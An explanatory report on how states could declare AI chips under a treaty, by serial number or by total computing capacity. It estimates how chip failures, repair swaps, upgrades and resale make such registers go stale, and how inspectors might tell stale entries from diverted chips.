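# Declaring AI chips by serial number or by total computing capacity when the hardware keeps changing

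## What states would declare, and why hardware changes matter

In a declaration of AI hardware, a state tells the other parties to an agreement what computing equipment it holds for training and running AI models. Most proposals to limit AI development by treaty need one, because inspectors cannot tell whether anything is missing without a record of what was there. A declaration could list the serial number of every chip or give only the total computing capacity of each site. Either version describes the equipment on a particular day and goes out of date through hardware churn, the continuing change that occurs as chips fail, technicians swap them, and owners buy newer models and sell old ones. How much that matters depends on the form the states chose and on what the other parties want to find out.

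No treaty requiring states to declare AI chips is in force. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), and in November their presidents agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither report mentions a declaration of chips. The most detailed text is a proposal, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found a registry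 of chip locations in seven. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), one of the most favorable assessments, says that arrangements both countries could accept still need research and testing.

### Why the proposals count chips

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Nearly all of this work is arithmetic, which researchers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Limits on training are easy to state in FLOP. For example, Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22.

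Outsiders cannot watch operations happen. They can count machines, though, and the machines set a ceiling on the operations:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second of each chip × seconds × share of top speed achieved

Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. A site with 100,000 of them could reach 10^24 in under three hours at full speed, or in seven hours at a more realistic 40%. A party that knows how many chips another state has, and where, therefore knows roughly which training runs that state could carry out. Today's largest projects need a great many chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "large-scale" to mean thousands of AI chips working for several months.

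Data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI, are far harder to control than computing power because anyone can copy a file. Independent scientists drew this contrast in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. They argued that computing power is necessary and that the amount used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade. Large clusters are physical objects that outsiders can detect and owners can withhold, and their capacity can be measured. Production is also concentrated, with TSMC of Taiwan making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues likewise concluded that it is easier to place verifiable limits on a physical asset than on data or algorithms.

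Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, gave several reasons to count chips rather than simply look for data centres. Secret data centres may be hard to find, the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch, and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so that no single building need look suspicious. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance? (2026)* adds that a run spread over many sites is less efficient and needs more hardware in total, which makes it harder to hide from a registry that covers most of the world's chips. Harack and colleagues plan for the case where the loss of efficiency is minimal, but chips remain the thing to track under either assumption.

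Better algorithms weaken this approach because they let developers reach the same result with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed has historically fallen by a factor of three each year, and their draft would restrict research partly for that reason. If the trend held, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 3,300 next year and 1,100 the year after. The number of missing chips that should worry an inspector would shrink at the same pace, so declarations would have to become more exact.

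### Chips, servers, sites and units

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for training and running AI models, and here it is the unit that inspectors count. The silicon sits on a module, a small board that also carries its memory and that technicians can replace as one piece. Several modules go into a server, commonly eight for the H100, and servers stand in racks. A site is the building or campus that holds the racks. Newer products blur these levels. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which the draft treaty lists as a server, is a rack of 72 accelerators, each with two large pieces of silicon. If a treaty used only the word "chip", parties could argue over whether that rack holds 72 or 144.

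A GPU's identifiers belong to its board. NVIDIA prints a serial number and a bar code on every GPU, and its software can display the serial number of a GPU in a running machine (NVIDIA 2023). The software also accepts a second identifier, the UUID, according to its manual.

FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures computing capacity, while FLOP without the "/s" measures an amount of work done or planned. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues use that figure to define one H100-equivalent as the capacity of one H100, whatever hardware supplies it.

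The precision matters, because the same chip runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. US export controls deal with this through Total Processing Performance, or TPP, which multiplies the rate by the bit length:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition in each step. An H100 completes 494.5 trillion such steps per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits, the rate doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP stays almost the same.

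All calculations from here on use an imagined site with 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers and a total capacity of 98.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Koopmanschap and Barten give a rule of thumb of 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the site would draw about 100 megawatts. It would hold about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that they cite as the world total.

### The same site in three forms

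A state could enter the example site in a declaration in any of the following ways. The serial number is invented.

| Form | Entry | Lines needed |
|---|---|---|
| Serial accounting | No. 1652023004417; H100; hall 2, rack 117, server 3, position 6; in service | 100,000 |
| Count by model | H100: 100,000 | 1 |
| Capacity declaration | 98.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision | 1 |

Serial accounting lists each chip by a unique identifier, with its type, location and status. Scher and colleagues ask for these identifiers, where available, in their draft treaty. A count by model gives the number of chips of each type, without identifiers. A capacity declaration gives only the site's total FLOP/s, the unit some proposals also use for their ceilings.

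Anyone who holds the first form can produce the second by sorting the lines by model and counting them. The second yields the third by multiplication and addition. If the site has n₁ chips of a model with speed r₁, n₂ of a model with speed r₂, and so on, then

total capacity = n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + …

For the example site the sum has one term, 100,000 × 989 trillion.

Nobody can work out which chips an operator has from their total computing capacity. A total of 98.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s could come from 100,000 H100s, from 100,000 H200s (a later Nvidia model with more memory but the same arithmetic speed), from about 317,000 older A100s at 312 trillion operations per second each, or from any number of mixtures. A count is even less help in identifying individual chips, because "100,000 H100s" is true of any 100,000 H100s that Nvidia ever made, and stays true if the operator swaps them all for other H100s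 overnight.

States would therefore have to choose a form of declaration early. A government that has filed serial numbers can switch to totals at any time, but switching from totals to serial numbers would mean sending people through the halls to read 100,000 labels. The resulting list would identify the chips present on the day of the reading, but it would not prove that the same chips were there on the day of the original declaration.

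### How much, where, and which chip

Parties may want a declaration for different purposes. They may want to know how much computing power a state has, where it keeps that power, or whether a particular chip is still in its declared location. The UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise listed capacity and location as separate things to verify.

Outsiders currently know the number of AI chips fairly well, their owners less well, and their locations poorly. Koopmanschap and Barten draw on counts by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Of the 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owns them. It identified the buildings for only 15%, though it looked only at large facilities and a determined search would find more. Outsiders have no general way to check individual chips.

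An honest capacity declaration is enough for the first purpose. It also serves the second, down to the level of the building, if the state files a separate total for each site. Inspectors can then visit a site and compare its size with the declared total. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes this as one use of inspections. The third purpose requires serial accounting.

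*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports (2026)* describes a procedure that depends on serial numbers. The US agency in charge of export controls would keep a central registry of serial numbers and owners, draw some numbers at random, and require the owners to send in those chips at short notice. Officials would compare each chip with the records and return it. An owner who had sold the chip abroad could not send a different H100 instead, because its serial number would not match. If the agency had only a count of chips by model, the owner could send any H100.

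Export enforcement cases show why individual chips matter. *5G CATS (2026)* collects recent American examples. Prosecutors allege that two people in California shipped controlled Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia between October 2022 and July 2025. An October 2026 indictment alleges that the owner of a server business used false paperwork to send more than $300 million of equipment along a similar route. Investigators reconstructed both cases from shipping and payment records, months or years later. These are alleged breaches of sales rules, and no state had declared the chips to anyone. The cases are evidence that large quantities of hardware can move without anyone noticing promptly, but they don't show that an inspected site would lose chips as easily.

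More detailed declarations also reveal more sensitive information. Harack and colleagues describe a "transparency-security tradeoff" in which a state may have to expose secrets to prove its compliance. The UN scientists warned that disclosing even basic facts such as location or capacity could reveal sensitive information, and a full list of chips contains both.

None of the three forms covers undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues therefore treat finding hidden data centres as a separate task from accounting for known ones. A registry that begins at the factory can narrow that gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* describes one that would track each chip from fabrication to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors track fissile material. A chip that never reached a declared site would still have a serial number on record, and somebody would have to explain where it went.

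### Stale entries, clerical errors and diversions

Suppose an inspector at the example site opens a server and finds a chip whose serial number does not match the one the register lists for that position.

Most likely, a chip failed last month, a technician replaced it with a spare, and the state has not yet filed its next update, which could be up to 90 days away under the draft by Scher and colleagues. This is a stale entry, which was true when the state declared it but no longer is, and nobody meant to deceive. A clerk may instead have typed a 6 for an 8 when compiling the register. This clerical error is also innocent, but the entry was false from the first day. Or somebody may have moved a working chip to an undeclared building and put a dead one from the storeroom in its place. This is a diversion, the secret removal of declared chips for use at an undeclared place.

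A stale entry, a mistyped serial number and a diverted chip all look the same to an inspector checking the server. To tell them apart, the inspector has to find out what happened to the chip listed in the register. If the entry is stale because the chip failed and was replaced, the operator should be able to produce the failed chip or papers for its return to the manufacturer. If a clerk mistyped the number, the chip in the server has been there all along, and the manufacturer's records will probably show that the listed chip does not exist or belongs to a customer elsewhere. If the listed chip was diverted, it exists and the site did hold it, but the operator cannot produce it.

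A careful diverter will also forge paperwork, and repair records are the natural choice because inspectors expect to see them. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by treating broken chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction, so an operator cannot write off a chip just by reporting it broken.

A capacity declaration leaves the same ambiguity. If a state declares 98.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s and inspectors find 98.8 × 10^18, the 0.1% gap equals about 100 H100s. The chips may be out for repair, an official may have rounded carelessly, or someone may have diverted the chips and be running them in a warehouse. In that last case, the diverter would have about six times the 16 H100-equivalents that the draft treaty would let anyone keep without monitoring. Without serial numbers, the inspectors can't ask about specific chips and can only ask the operator to explain the difference.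 How suspicious the gap is depends on how many chips an honest site has out of service in an ordinary month.

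## How many chips fail, are swapped, upgraded or sold each year

An honest site with 100,000 chips, like the one in the example, would have several hundred out of service on an ordinary day, so a gap of 100 H100s would be unremarkable. The best evidence comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 448 A100s and 608 H100s. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) found that Delta's A100 servers were available 99.4% of the time and its H100 servers 99.3%. At those rates, 600 to 700 of the example site's chips would be down at any moment. Nearly all of them would return to service with the same serial number.

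### What each kind of change alters

Each kind of hardware churn affects a different part of a declaration.

| Change | Which chips are present | How many | Which model | Working capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Same chips | Same | Same | Falls |
| Repair swap | Old chip leaves, replacement arrives | Same | Usually the same | Recovers |
| Upgrade | Old chips leave, newer ones arrive | May rise or fall | Changes | Usually rises |
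| Resale | Sold chips leave | Falls | Same for those that stay | Falls |

One change often leads to another. A failed chip stays in its slot until a technician swaps it, and an operator that upgrades has old chips to sell. A swap can also be an upgrade. For example, a manufacturer short of H100s might send an H200 as the replacement, which would change the count by model but not the arithmetic capacity.

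### Errors, outages and replacements

Published failure rates are hard to compare because sources define "failure" differently. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites one failure every 7.9 hours on clusters of 1,024 chips, or about 1.1 failures per chip per year. On Delta, technicians replaced fewer than 1% of chips per year. Both figures can be right because most failures don't lead to a replacement.

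Some errors clear when the operator restarts the program or resets the chip. Other faults take a chip out of service for hours or weeks until someone repairs it. A few are permanent, so a technician replaces the chip. Only replacement changes the serial number at that position.

An H100 can often stay in service after a memory fault. It corrects single-bit errors automatically. If it detects an error that it can't correct, the driver stops the affected program and marks the faulty row of memory, and at the next reset the chip substitutes one of its 512 spare rows. NVIDIA lists this row substitution for its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell generations, which include the A100, H100 and B200 respectively. On Delta, these mechanisms dealt with 92% of the H100s' uncorrectable memory errors. One H100 server was back in service 19 hours after such an error in November 2024, and another needed only a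 two-minute reboot, both without a new chip.

Most other faults are just as easy to fix. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) lists seven error codes from a cluster of 504 B200s. Three require only restarting the program, three require resetting the chip, and one, which means the chip has dropped off the server's internal connection, requires a reboot. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that the most common problem on Vela, IBM's training cluster, was a slowdown in the link between a chip and the rest of its server, and that a reset fixed it at least 95% of the time.

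A chip that the operator has stopped using may stay in its machine. According to Li and colleagues, Huawei grades faults in its AI processors on six levels, from harmless faults that need no action to critical ones that cause the system to isolate the processor. Their recovery software treats an isolated processor as unreachable, although it is still in the machine. An inspector reading labels would find the right serial number in the declared position, even though the chip no longer provides any computing capacity.

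*AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) describes how a server is repaired when a fault persists. Software first tests the server and tries an automatic repair. If that doesn't work, technicians take over. The server then returns to the cluster, or the operator retires it after too many failures. In the paper's simulation, which uses illustrative numbers, an automatic repair takes about 30 minutes and a manual one three days. Repairs can fail without anyone noticing, and operators sometimes retire healthy servers by mistake.

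### Counts of replaced chips

Direct counts of replacements are much rarer than counts of errors. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025), for example, draws on memory-error logs from 10,693 chips in three supercomputers, but an error log doesn't show how many chips technicians removed. Delta and the B200 cluster are useful because their operators recorded both. The yearly rate follows from

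yearly replacement rate = chips replaced ÷ (chips in the study × days ÷ 365)

| Source | Chips | Days | Recorded faults | Chips replaced | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 448 A100s | 895 | 14,821 errors | 4 | 0.4% |
| Cui and colleagues | 608 H100s | 146 | 1,821 errors | 2 | 0.8% |
| Lablup | 504 B200s | 55 | 13 GPU hardware failures | 1 documented | 1.3% |

The four A100s would no longer start up. The two H100s had memory errors that the spare rows could not fix. The B200 used 254 spare rows over the 55 days and reported no uncorrectable errors before its server stopped recognising it. Most errors on Delta had little to do with worn-out hardware. Of the 1,821 on the H100s, 1,737 came from the unit that manages access to memory, and a bug in a user's program can trigger such errors.

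With so few replacements, chance could have changed these rates a lot. A standard 95% interval is 0.1% to 3.0% a year for Delta's H100s and almost zero to about 7% a year for the B200s.

Rates may also be higher at a large AI site. The Delta figures leave out the first months of testing, when technicians replaced hardware and errors came about ten times as often as they did later. Delta's chips were also busy only 41% to 51% of the time on average, mostly with small jobs, while the B200s ran above 99% during stable training. A 3% rate for the example site is therefore cautious. It is several times what Delta recorded, but the H100 data don't rule it out.

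### Where the 9% figure comes from

Discussions of GPU reliability often cite a much higher figure of about 9% a year. It goes back to Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, reported in 2024. That run, on up to 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Pattabiraman and colleagues, two of whom work at Meta, give 466 failures, which probably includes planned stops.

According to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), faults in the GPUs and the links between them caused 30% of the 419 interruptions, and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 17%. Treating each of these as a failed chip gives

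419 × (0.30 + 0.17) ≈ 197 failures

197 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 1.2% of the chips in 54 days

1.2% × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 8.1% a year

The 9% figure is probably the same calculation with a slightly higher count, since 218 failures would give exactly that.

The result is a replacement rate only if every interruption ended with a new chip and the 54 days were typical of a whole year, and neither is likely. On the B200 cluster, one server failed on October 20, November 9 and November 29, each time with an error that calls for a reset or reboot. Another failed twice in one day. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) likewise reports that, on a cluster of thousands of GPUs, machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair. The operators cut that cluster's daily failure rate from 2% to 0.1%, partly by fixing recurring faults, so a rate from a cluster's early months can be far too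 high for later ones.

Lablup documented one swap alongside 13 GPU hardware failures. If the same ratio of swaps to failures held for the Llama 3 run, its 8.1% would fall to about 0.6%, close to Delta's rates. But that ratio is based on a single swap and could easily be several times too high or too low.

Counting interruptions can also miss replacements, such as chips that slow down without stopping the run or that technicians remove between runs as a precaution. These omissions are probably smaller than the overcount from resets, so 9% is better used as a high case than as an estimate.

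At the Llama 3 rate, the example site would have about 47 interruptions a day, or one every half hour, including those caused by software and networks. Lablup cites what appears to be an independent estimate of the same frequency for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. An inspector could not keep up if they treated each interruption as a possible missing chip.

### Repairs that replace several chips at once

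The rates above count faulty chips. A single fault can change more than one serial number if technicians replace a larger unit.

The clearest case is IBM's Vela cluster, where on average about 2% of servers crashed each month over two years, and as many as 5% in the worst case. Li and colleagues shorten this to "2-5%" of nodes, which makes the worst case sound ordinary. The percentages refer to servers, not chips. A main cause was failure of the baseboard, the large circuit board that holds all the GPUs in a server. When a baseboard failed, IBM had to take the GPU system out of the cluster, and the vendor usually fixed or replaced it.

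How a repair affects the serial numbers depends on the vendor's method. If the vendor sends a new board with eight new chips, eight numbers change, even if seven of the old chips still worked. If technicians move the good chips to a new board, at most one number changes. If the vendor repairs the original board, the same eight chips leave and later return.

For the example site, let k be the number of chips in each unit that technicians replace:

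serial numbers changed per year = faulty chips per year × k

This calculation assumes that each fault occurs in a different unit, which is close enough when faults are rare. With 3,000 faulty chips a year, 3,000 serial numbers would change if technicians replaced single chips, and 24,000 if they replaced boards of eight. Nvidia's newer racks with 72 accelerators could fall in between. If technicians replaced trays of four, 12,000 serial numbers would change. The B200 cluster can't be used to estimate the figure for these racks, because its chips are in ordinary eight-chip servers.

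As a check, Vela's crash rate of 2% a month would mean 3,000 crashes a year among the example site's 12,500 servers. Replacing one chip per crash would give the 3% low case, and replacing a whole board of eight chips would give 24%. The true figure for a cluster like Vela should be well below 24%, since failed memory in the host computer and faults in the links between GPUs also caused crashes. The high case of 9% isn't plausible if every failure means replacing a whole board, because the site would then replace 9,000 boards a year. That would affect 6% of servers every month, which is above Vela's highest rate.

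### How long repairs last and how many spares they require

How long repairs take matters as much as how many there are. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 72,550 repair tickets from one of Meta's AI platforms over four years, about 50 a day. A ticket may end without a new chip, so the total isn't a reliable count of replacements. Problems confined to one layer of the system, such as the hardware, took an average of 5.5 days to resolve. Those that spread through the hardware, firmware, management software and job scheduling took 36.5 days, though there were only 528 of them.

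The average number of chips away for repair is

servers removed per year × days away ÷ 365 × chips per server

If the example site removed 3,000 servers a year for 5.5 days each, about 360 chips would be away at any time. If each server were gone for 36.5 days, 2,400 chips would be away. An operator can't always shorten the wait. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that repair time on a cluster of about 1,700 to 2,100 accelerators, which ran from March to August 2025, depended mainly on when outside firms could service the hardware.

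To keep a large training run going in the meantime, operators need spare servers. Cui and colleagues projected that a job would need 5% extra capacity to stay available 99.9% of the time. In an earlier version of the study, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), they simulated a month-long job, which needed 5% spare capacity if recovery took 5 minutes and 20% if it took 40. In practice, IBM kept about 10% of Vela's servers as a buffer, and the B200 cluster had 3 spare servers out of 63.

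For the example site, 5% to 20% would mean 5,000 to 20,000 chips in addition to those running the main job. These chips and their servers work and are often running smaller jobs, and a state would have to declare them too.

### Upgrades, service life and resale

Upgrades change far more serial numbers than repairs do. New GPU architectures arrive every 12 to 18 months, according to Kulkarni and colleagues, but operators keep hardware for longer than that. The Meta platform with the 72,550 tickets had been in production for four years, and Delta's A100s for about two and a half years when the study ended. Both platforms were still running, so these figures are minimums for the platforms, though individual chips may have been younger.

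If an operator replaces every chip at the same age, the yearly turnover is the number of chips divided by that age. The example site would replace 25,000 chips a year with a service life of four years, or about 16,700 with a service life of six. Both numbers are well above the 9,000 in the high repair case.

Operators buy in batches, so a site's hardware changes little for long periods and then changes a lot at once, which the yearly average doesn't show. The calculations here assume one upgrade that replaces 40% of the site, or 40,000 H100s in 5,000 servers. On a four-year cycle, upgrades of that size would come about every 19 months.

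The effect on capacity depends on how many new chips the operator buys. Suppose the new model is 2.5 times as fast as an H100. If the operator installs 40,000 of them, the site still has 100,000 chips, but its capacity rises from 98.9 × 10^18 to 158.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Keeping capacity constant would take only 16,000 new chips, and the chip count would fall to 76,000. An outsider who saw only the count would think the site had shrunk by about a quarter.

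Resale volumes are harder to estimate because the reliability studies follow a chip only while it is in the cluster. After an upgrade, the owner might sell the old chips, move them to another of its own sites, or scrap them. A fair range for resales at the example site is therefore from none to all 40,000. Each sale removes an entry from one declaration and should add one to another, possibly in a different country and months later.

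Even part of that range is a lot of computing power. The owner could supply 2,500 buyers by selling all 40,000 chips in lots of 16, the largest number that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. A working four-year-old chip may be uncompetitive for its first owner, but it still performs as many operations per second as when it was new.

### A year at the example site

The low and high cases below are assumptions. The first column applies the measured rate for Delta's H100s, which is based on two replacements, to show how much higher the assumptions are.

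| Chips leaving their declared positions in a year | Delta's H100 rate (0.8%) | Low case (3%) | High case (9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair swaps, one chip at a time | 800 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Average per day | 2 | 8 | 25 |
| One upgrade of 40% | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Total in a year with an upgrade | 40,800 | 43,000 | 49,000 |
| Of these, possibly sold | 0–40,000 | 0–40,000 | 0–40,000 |

If repairs and upgrades both replace chips one for one, as many new serial numbers arrive as leave. Repairs that replace whole boards would raise the 3,000 in the low case to as many as 24,000, so the size of the repair unit matters more than whether the rate is 3% or 9%.

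In a year with an upgrade, the upgrade accounts for more than 80% of departures even in the high case. Operators plan upgrades months ahead, and each upgrade generates purchase orders and shipping records for thousands of chips at a time. Repair swaps are fewer but happen every day, one or a few at a time, in whichever servers fail. In the low case, the example site would make about 740 repair swaps in the 90 days that the draft treaty allows between updates.

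## Declaring every chip by serial number

A register of serial numbers can keep up with repairs, upgrades and sales if it works like a bank's ledger, which records every movement as well as the current balance. Each chip has one entry, and whoever moves the chip reports the move so that the keeper of the register can update the entry.

Two rules make a ledger of serial numbers useful to an inspector. Each serial number may appear only once, so a duplicate points to a typing error or a forged label. Entries also may not disappear, so a chip that leaves one place must either arrive at another or be destroyed in front of a witness.

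### Two proposals from 2023

Two papers from 2023, each citing the other, worked out the idea for AI chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes chip accounts in an appendix meant to show that reliable accounting is possible, and explicitly warns that this is not a policy suggestion. States would tell an international organisation the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip and every machine used to make such chips, and would keep that information current. Data-centre chips would be allowed in production facilities, data centres, storage facilities, facilities that destroy chips and, for a limited time, in transit between them. A chip found anywhere else would be a violation, whatever it was computing.

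*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a "chip owner directory" that links each chip's identifier to its owner. Inspectors would need this list to draw a random sample of chips and read their logs to check what they had been computing. Custody records would begin at the factory, before workers cut the silicon wafer into chips, and the most recent holder would be responsible for anything that went missing on the way to the buyer. After delivery, the directory would need updating whenever an owner resold or damaged a chip. An owner who reported a large number of chips lost or destroyed beyond recognition would face an investigation.

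The two registers go out of date for different reasons. If a company moves 1,000 chips from one of its buildings to another, all 1,000 entries in Baker's accounts become wrong, but Shavit's directory stays correct because the owner hasn't changed. Shavit's directory can leave out the building because the owner could send a selected chip to a neutral inspection site. An agreement meant to show where computing power is concentrated would need locations, like Baker's. Baker wrote that states should update "regularly" and Shavit that the directory must stay up to date, but neither set a deadline for updates.

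### Five states and the events between them

Baker's permitted places, with a separate state for repair, give a simple set of states for the ledger.

| State | Where the chip is | Event that puts it there | Evidence an inspector can ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | In a server at a declared site | A technician fits it | The chip itself, in its position |
| In repair | In the site's workshop or at the vendor's depot | A technician removes it as faulty | Fault log, return papers |
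| In transit | Between two declared places | The sender hands it to a carrier | Transfer notice, carrier's receipt |
| Stored | In a storeroom, as a spare or as surplus | A delivery, or the removal of a working chip | The chip itself, on its shelf |
| Destroyed | Nowhere | Officials watch its destruction | Certificate |

Only "destroyed" is final. A chip can pass through the other four many times.

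The ledger needs a separate status for chips under repair, because repair is an easy excuse for a missing chip. If the ledger records when the chip left, who carried it and which depot received it, an inspector can call the depot to check.

### Article V of the draft agreement

Baker and Shavit described what a register should contain. Scher and colleagues wrote the fullest treaty text for one in Article V of their November 2025 draft. Article V applies to any "covered chip cluster", a set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s.

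Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to move all such clusters into declared facilities and file a register of them with the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspection and technical agency. The register would have to list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their "serial or other unique identifiers where available", and the connections between them. States would file an update at least every 90 days.

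The words "where available" allow a state to declare hardware without a readable number, but they also weaken the requirement. A state that declares 5,000 chips without identifiers has in effect given only a count by model for those chips. The draft has no rule for when an identifier counts as unavailable, so inspectors would probably have to ask the manufacturer.

Transfers of AI chips have a separate, stricter timetable. A state must give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, at home or abroad. The technical body must approve the transfer before it goes ahead, and inspectors may watch. Article VI adds a presumption of approval for transfers between members. A state can report an emergency transfer afterwards, but only if the reason for it was safety or security.

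Article V also requires broken and surplus chips to be counted as working until officials certify their destruction, so the register needs no field for a chip's condition. Nobody may destroy a chip without oversight, or salvage or resell its parts without permission.

### One failure, one swap, one upgrade and one resale

One H100 at the example site has a serial number ending in 4417. If the state files its register on March 1, the next update is due by May 30.

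**Failure.** On March 11 the chip stops responding, and a reset does not fix it. The draft doesn't require anyone to report this. The entry is still true because the chip is in its declared position and the agreement counts it as working.

On March 12 a technician takes the dead chip, 4417, to the workshop and fits a spare from the storeroom. If the register lists each chip's position, the entries for both chips are now wrong, and they can stay wrong for 79 days without breaching the draft's deadlines.

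The operator wants to send 4417 back to the manufacturer. It tells its government, which notifies the technical body on March 13, so the chip can leave on March 27 at the earliest. An ordinary repair is not an emergency under the draft. The manufacturer's replacement needs 14 days' notice as well, so the site has to live off its own spares in the meantime. The number of spares needed to cover that wait is

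swaps per year × 14 ÷ 365

which gives about 115 chips at a 3% replacement rate and 345 at 9%. That is a small burden for a site that would keep thousands of spare chips anyway. A similar number of dead chips would be sitting in the workshop waiting for permission to leave. The paperwork could be more annoying than the wait, because the draft leaves open whether one notice could cover a month's returns or whether each of 8 to 25 chips a day needs its own.

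Because dead chips count as working, a literal reading of the definition also makes a vendor's repair depot with 17 broken H100s a covered chip cluster, which its government must declare and open to inspection. Scher and colleagues may not have had repair depots in mind, but the result is sensible, since chips could easily go missing from a depot that handles thousands of returns.

If the manufacturer repairs chip 4417, it comes back under the same serial number. If not, its entry stays open until a destruction certificate is issued, and the state's declared total until then is 100,001 H100s. A state that put off certification for a year would add about 3,000 failed chips to its total in the low case. If the agreement also capped total capacity, those chips would count toward the cap, which would give the state a reason to have them destroyed promptly.

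In an upgrade, the operator replaces 40,000 H100s with a newer model. It knows the dates months ahead, so it can easily give 14 days' notice. The government announces that the old chips are leaving and the new ones are arriving. The new chips should already be on record, because Article VI would have the technical body coordinate their monitoring from fabrication to installation.

If the operator finishes the work in the week after an update, 40% of the site's entries in the 90-day register will be wrong for nearly three months. An inspector could explain almost all of these errors by reading the register together with the transfer notices.

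**Resale.** The operator sells some of the old H100s to a company abroad. Both governments and the technical body have to agree on the route, who holds the chips along the way and how the buyer confirms receipt. The safest rule would be to close the seller's entry only when the buyer's government confirms that the same serial numbers have arrived. Otherwise a shipment could be removed from one country's list without being added to the other's.

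A seller could also claim that any chip an inspector asks for had left the day before. Baker suggested requiring sites to keep chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them. The 14-day notice achieves much the same, because an operator could not explain a missing chip by citing an unannounced shipment.

Small sales are a bigger gap. A buyer with no more than 16 H100s does not have to appear in the register, so a chip sold to such a buyer leaves it for good. States would have to make "reasonable efforts" to watch these sales. Scher and colleagues considered but rejected a stricter rule that would register every loose chip, partly because they expect few to remain once states have catalogued the large clusters. That seems right for the first inventory, but less safe after several years of upgrades, when tens of thousands of used chips could come onto the market at once. The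 draft forbids breaking up clusters to escape registration, but an owner selling old hardware has an obvious commercial reason to break them up.

### How much of the register is wrong on a given day

Immediately after a perfect update no entry is stale. From then on, each replacement makes one more position wrong. For a site with N chips, a yearly replacement rate r and T days between updates,

stale entries just before an update = N × r × T ÷ 365

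The number climbs in a nearly straight line from zero to that peak, so the average over the whole period is half of it:

average stale entries = ½ × N × r × T ÷ 365

At a 9% replacement rate and 90 days between updates, the example site has 100,000 × 0.09 × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ 2,200 wrong entries just before the update and about 1,100 on average. At 3%, the peak is about 740 and the average 370. The formula slightly overstates the number, by about 25 at the 9% peak, because technicians sometimes replace a chip twice in the same position, which makes only one entry wrong.

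Other details affect the number of wrong entries more. If technicians replace whole boards of eight chips, the 3% case produces about 5,900 stale entries by the end of the quarter. If each replacement was already registered as a stored spare, its entry is wrong too, which doubles the number of wrong entries. A government that takes ten days to collect its operators' lists files a register that is already ten days old, which adds about 250 wrong entries in the high case.

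More frequent reports would shrink the problem in proportion.

| Reporting rule | Reports a year | Peak at 3% | Average at 3% | Peak at 9% | Average at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 90 days | 4 | 740 | 370 | 2,200 | 1,100 |
| Every 30 days | 12 | 250 | 120 | 740 | 370 |
| Every 7 days | 52 | 58 | 29 | 170 | 86 |
| Each swap, one day later | 3,000 or 9,000 | 8 | 8 | 25 | 25 |

Monthly reports at the high replacement rate leave as many wrong entries as quarterly reports at the low rate. Because the replacement rates are so uncertain, the reporting interval is easier to control.

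Reporting each swap also makes it harder to pass off a diverted chip as a failed one, an advantage the table does not show. Suppose an inspector finds on day 60 that a chip is missing. Under quarterly reporting, the operator can say that it failed on day 55 and that the report is not yet due. Under next-day reporting, that answer works only if the operator had already reported the failure on day 56, before knowing which chip the inspector would pick. An operator planning to divert chips would have to invent failures in advance and keep the reported failure rate plausible for months.

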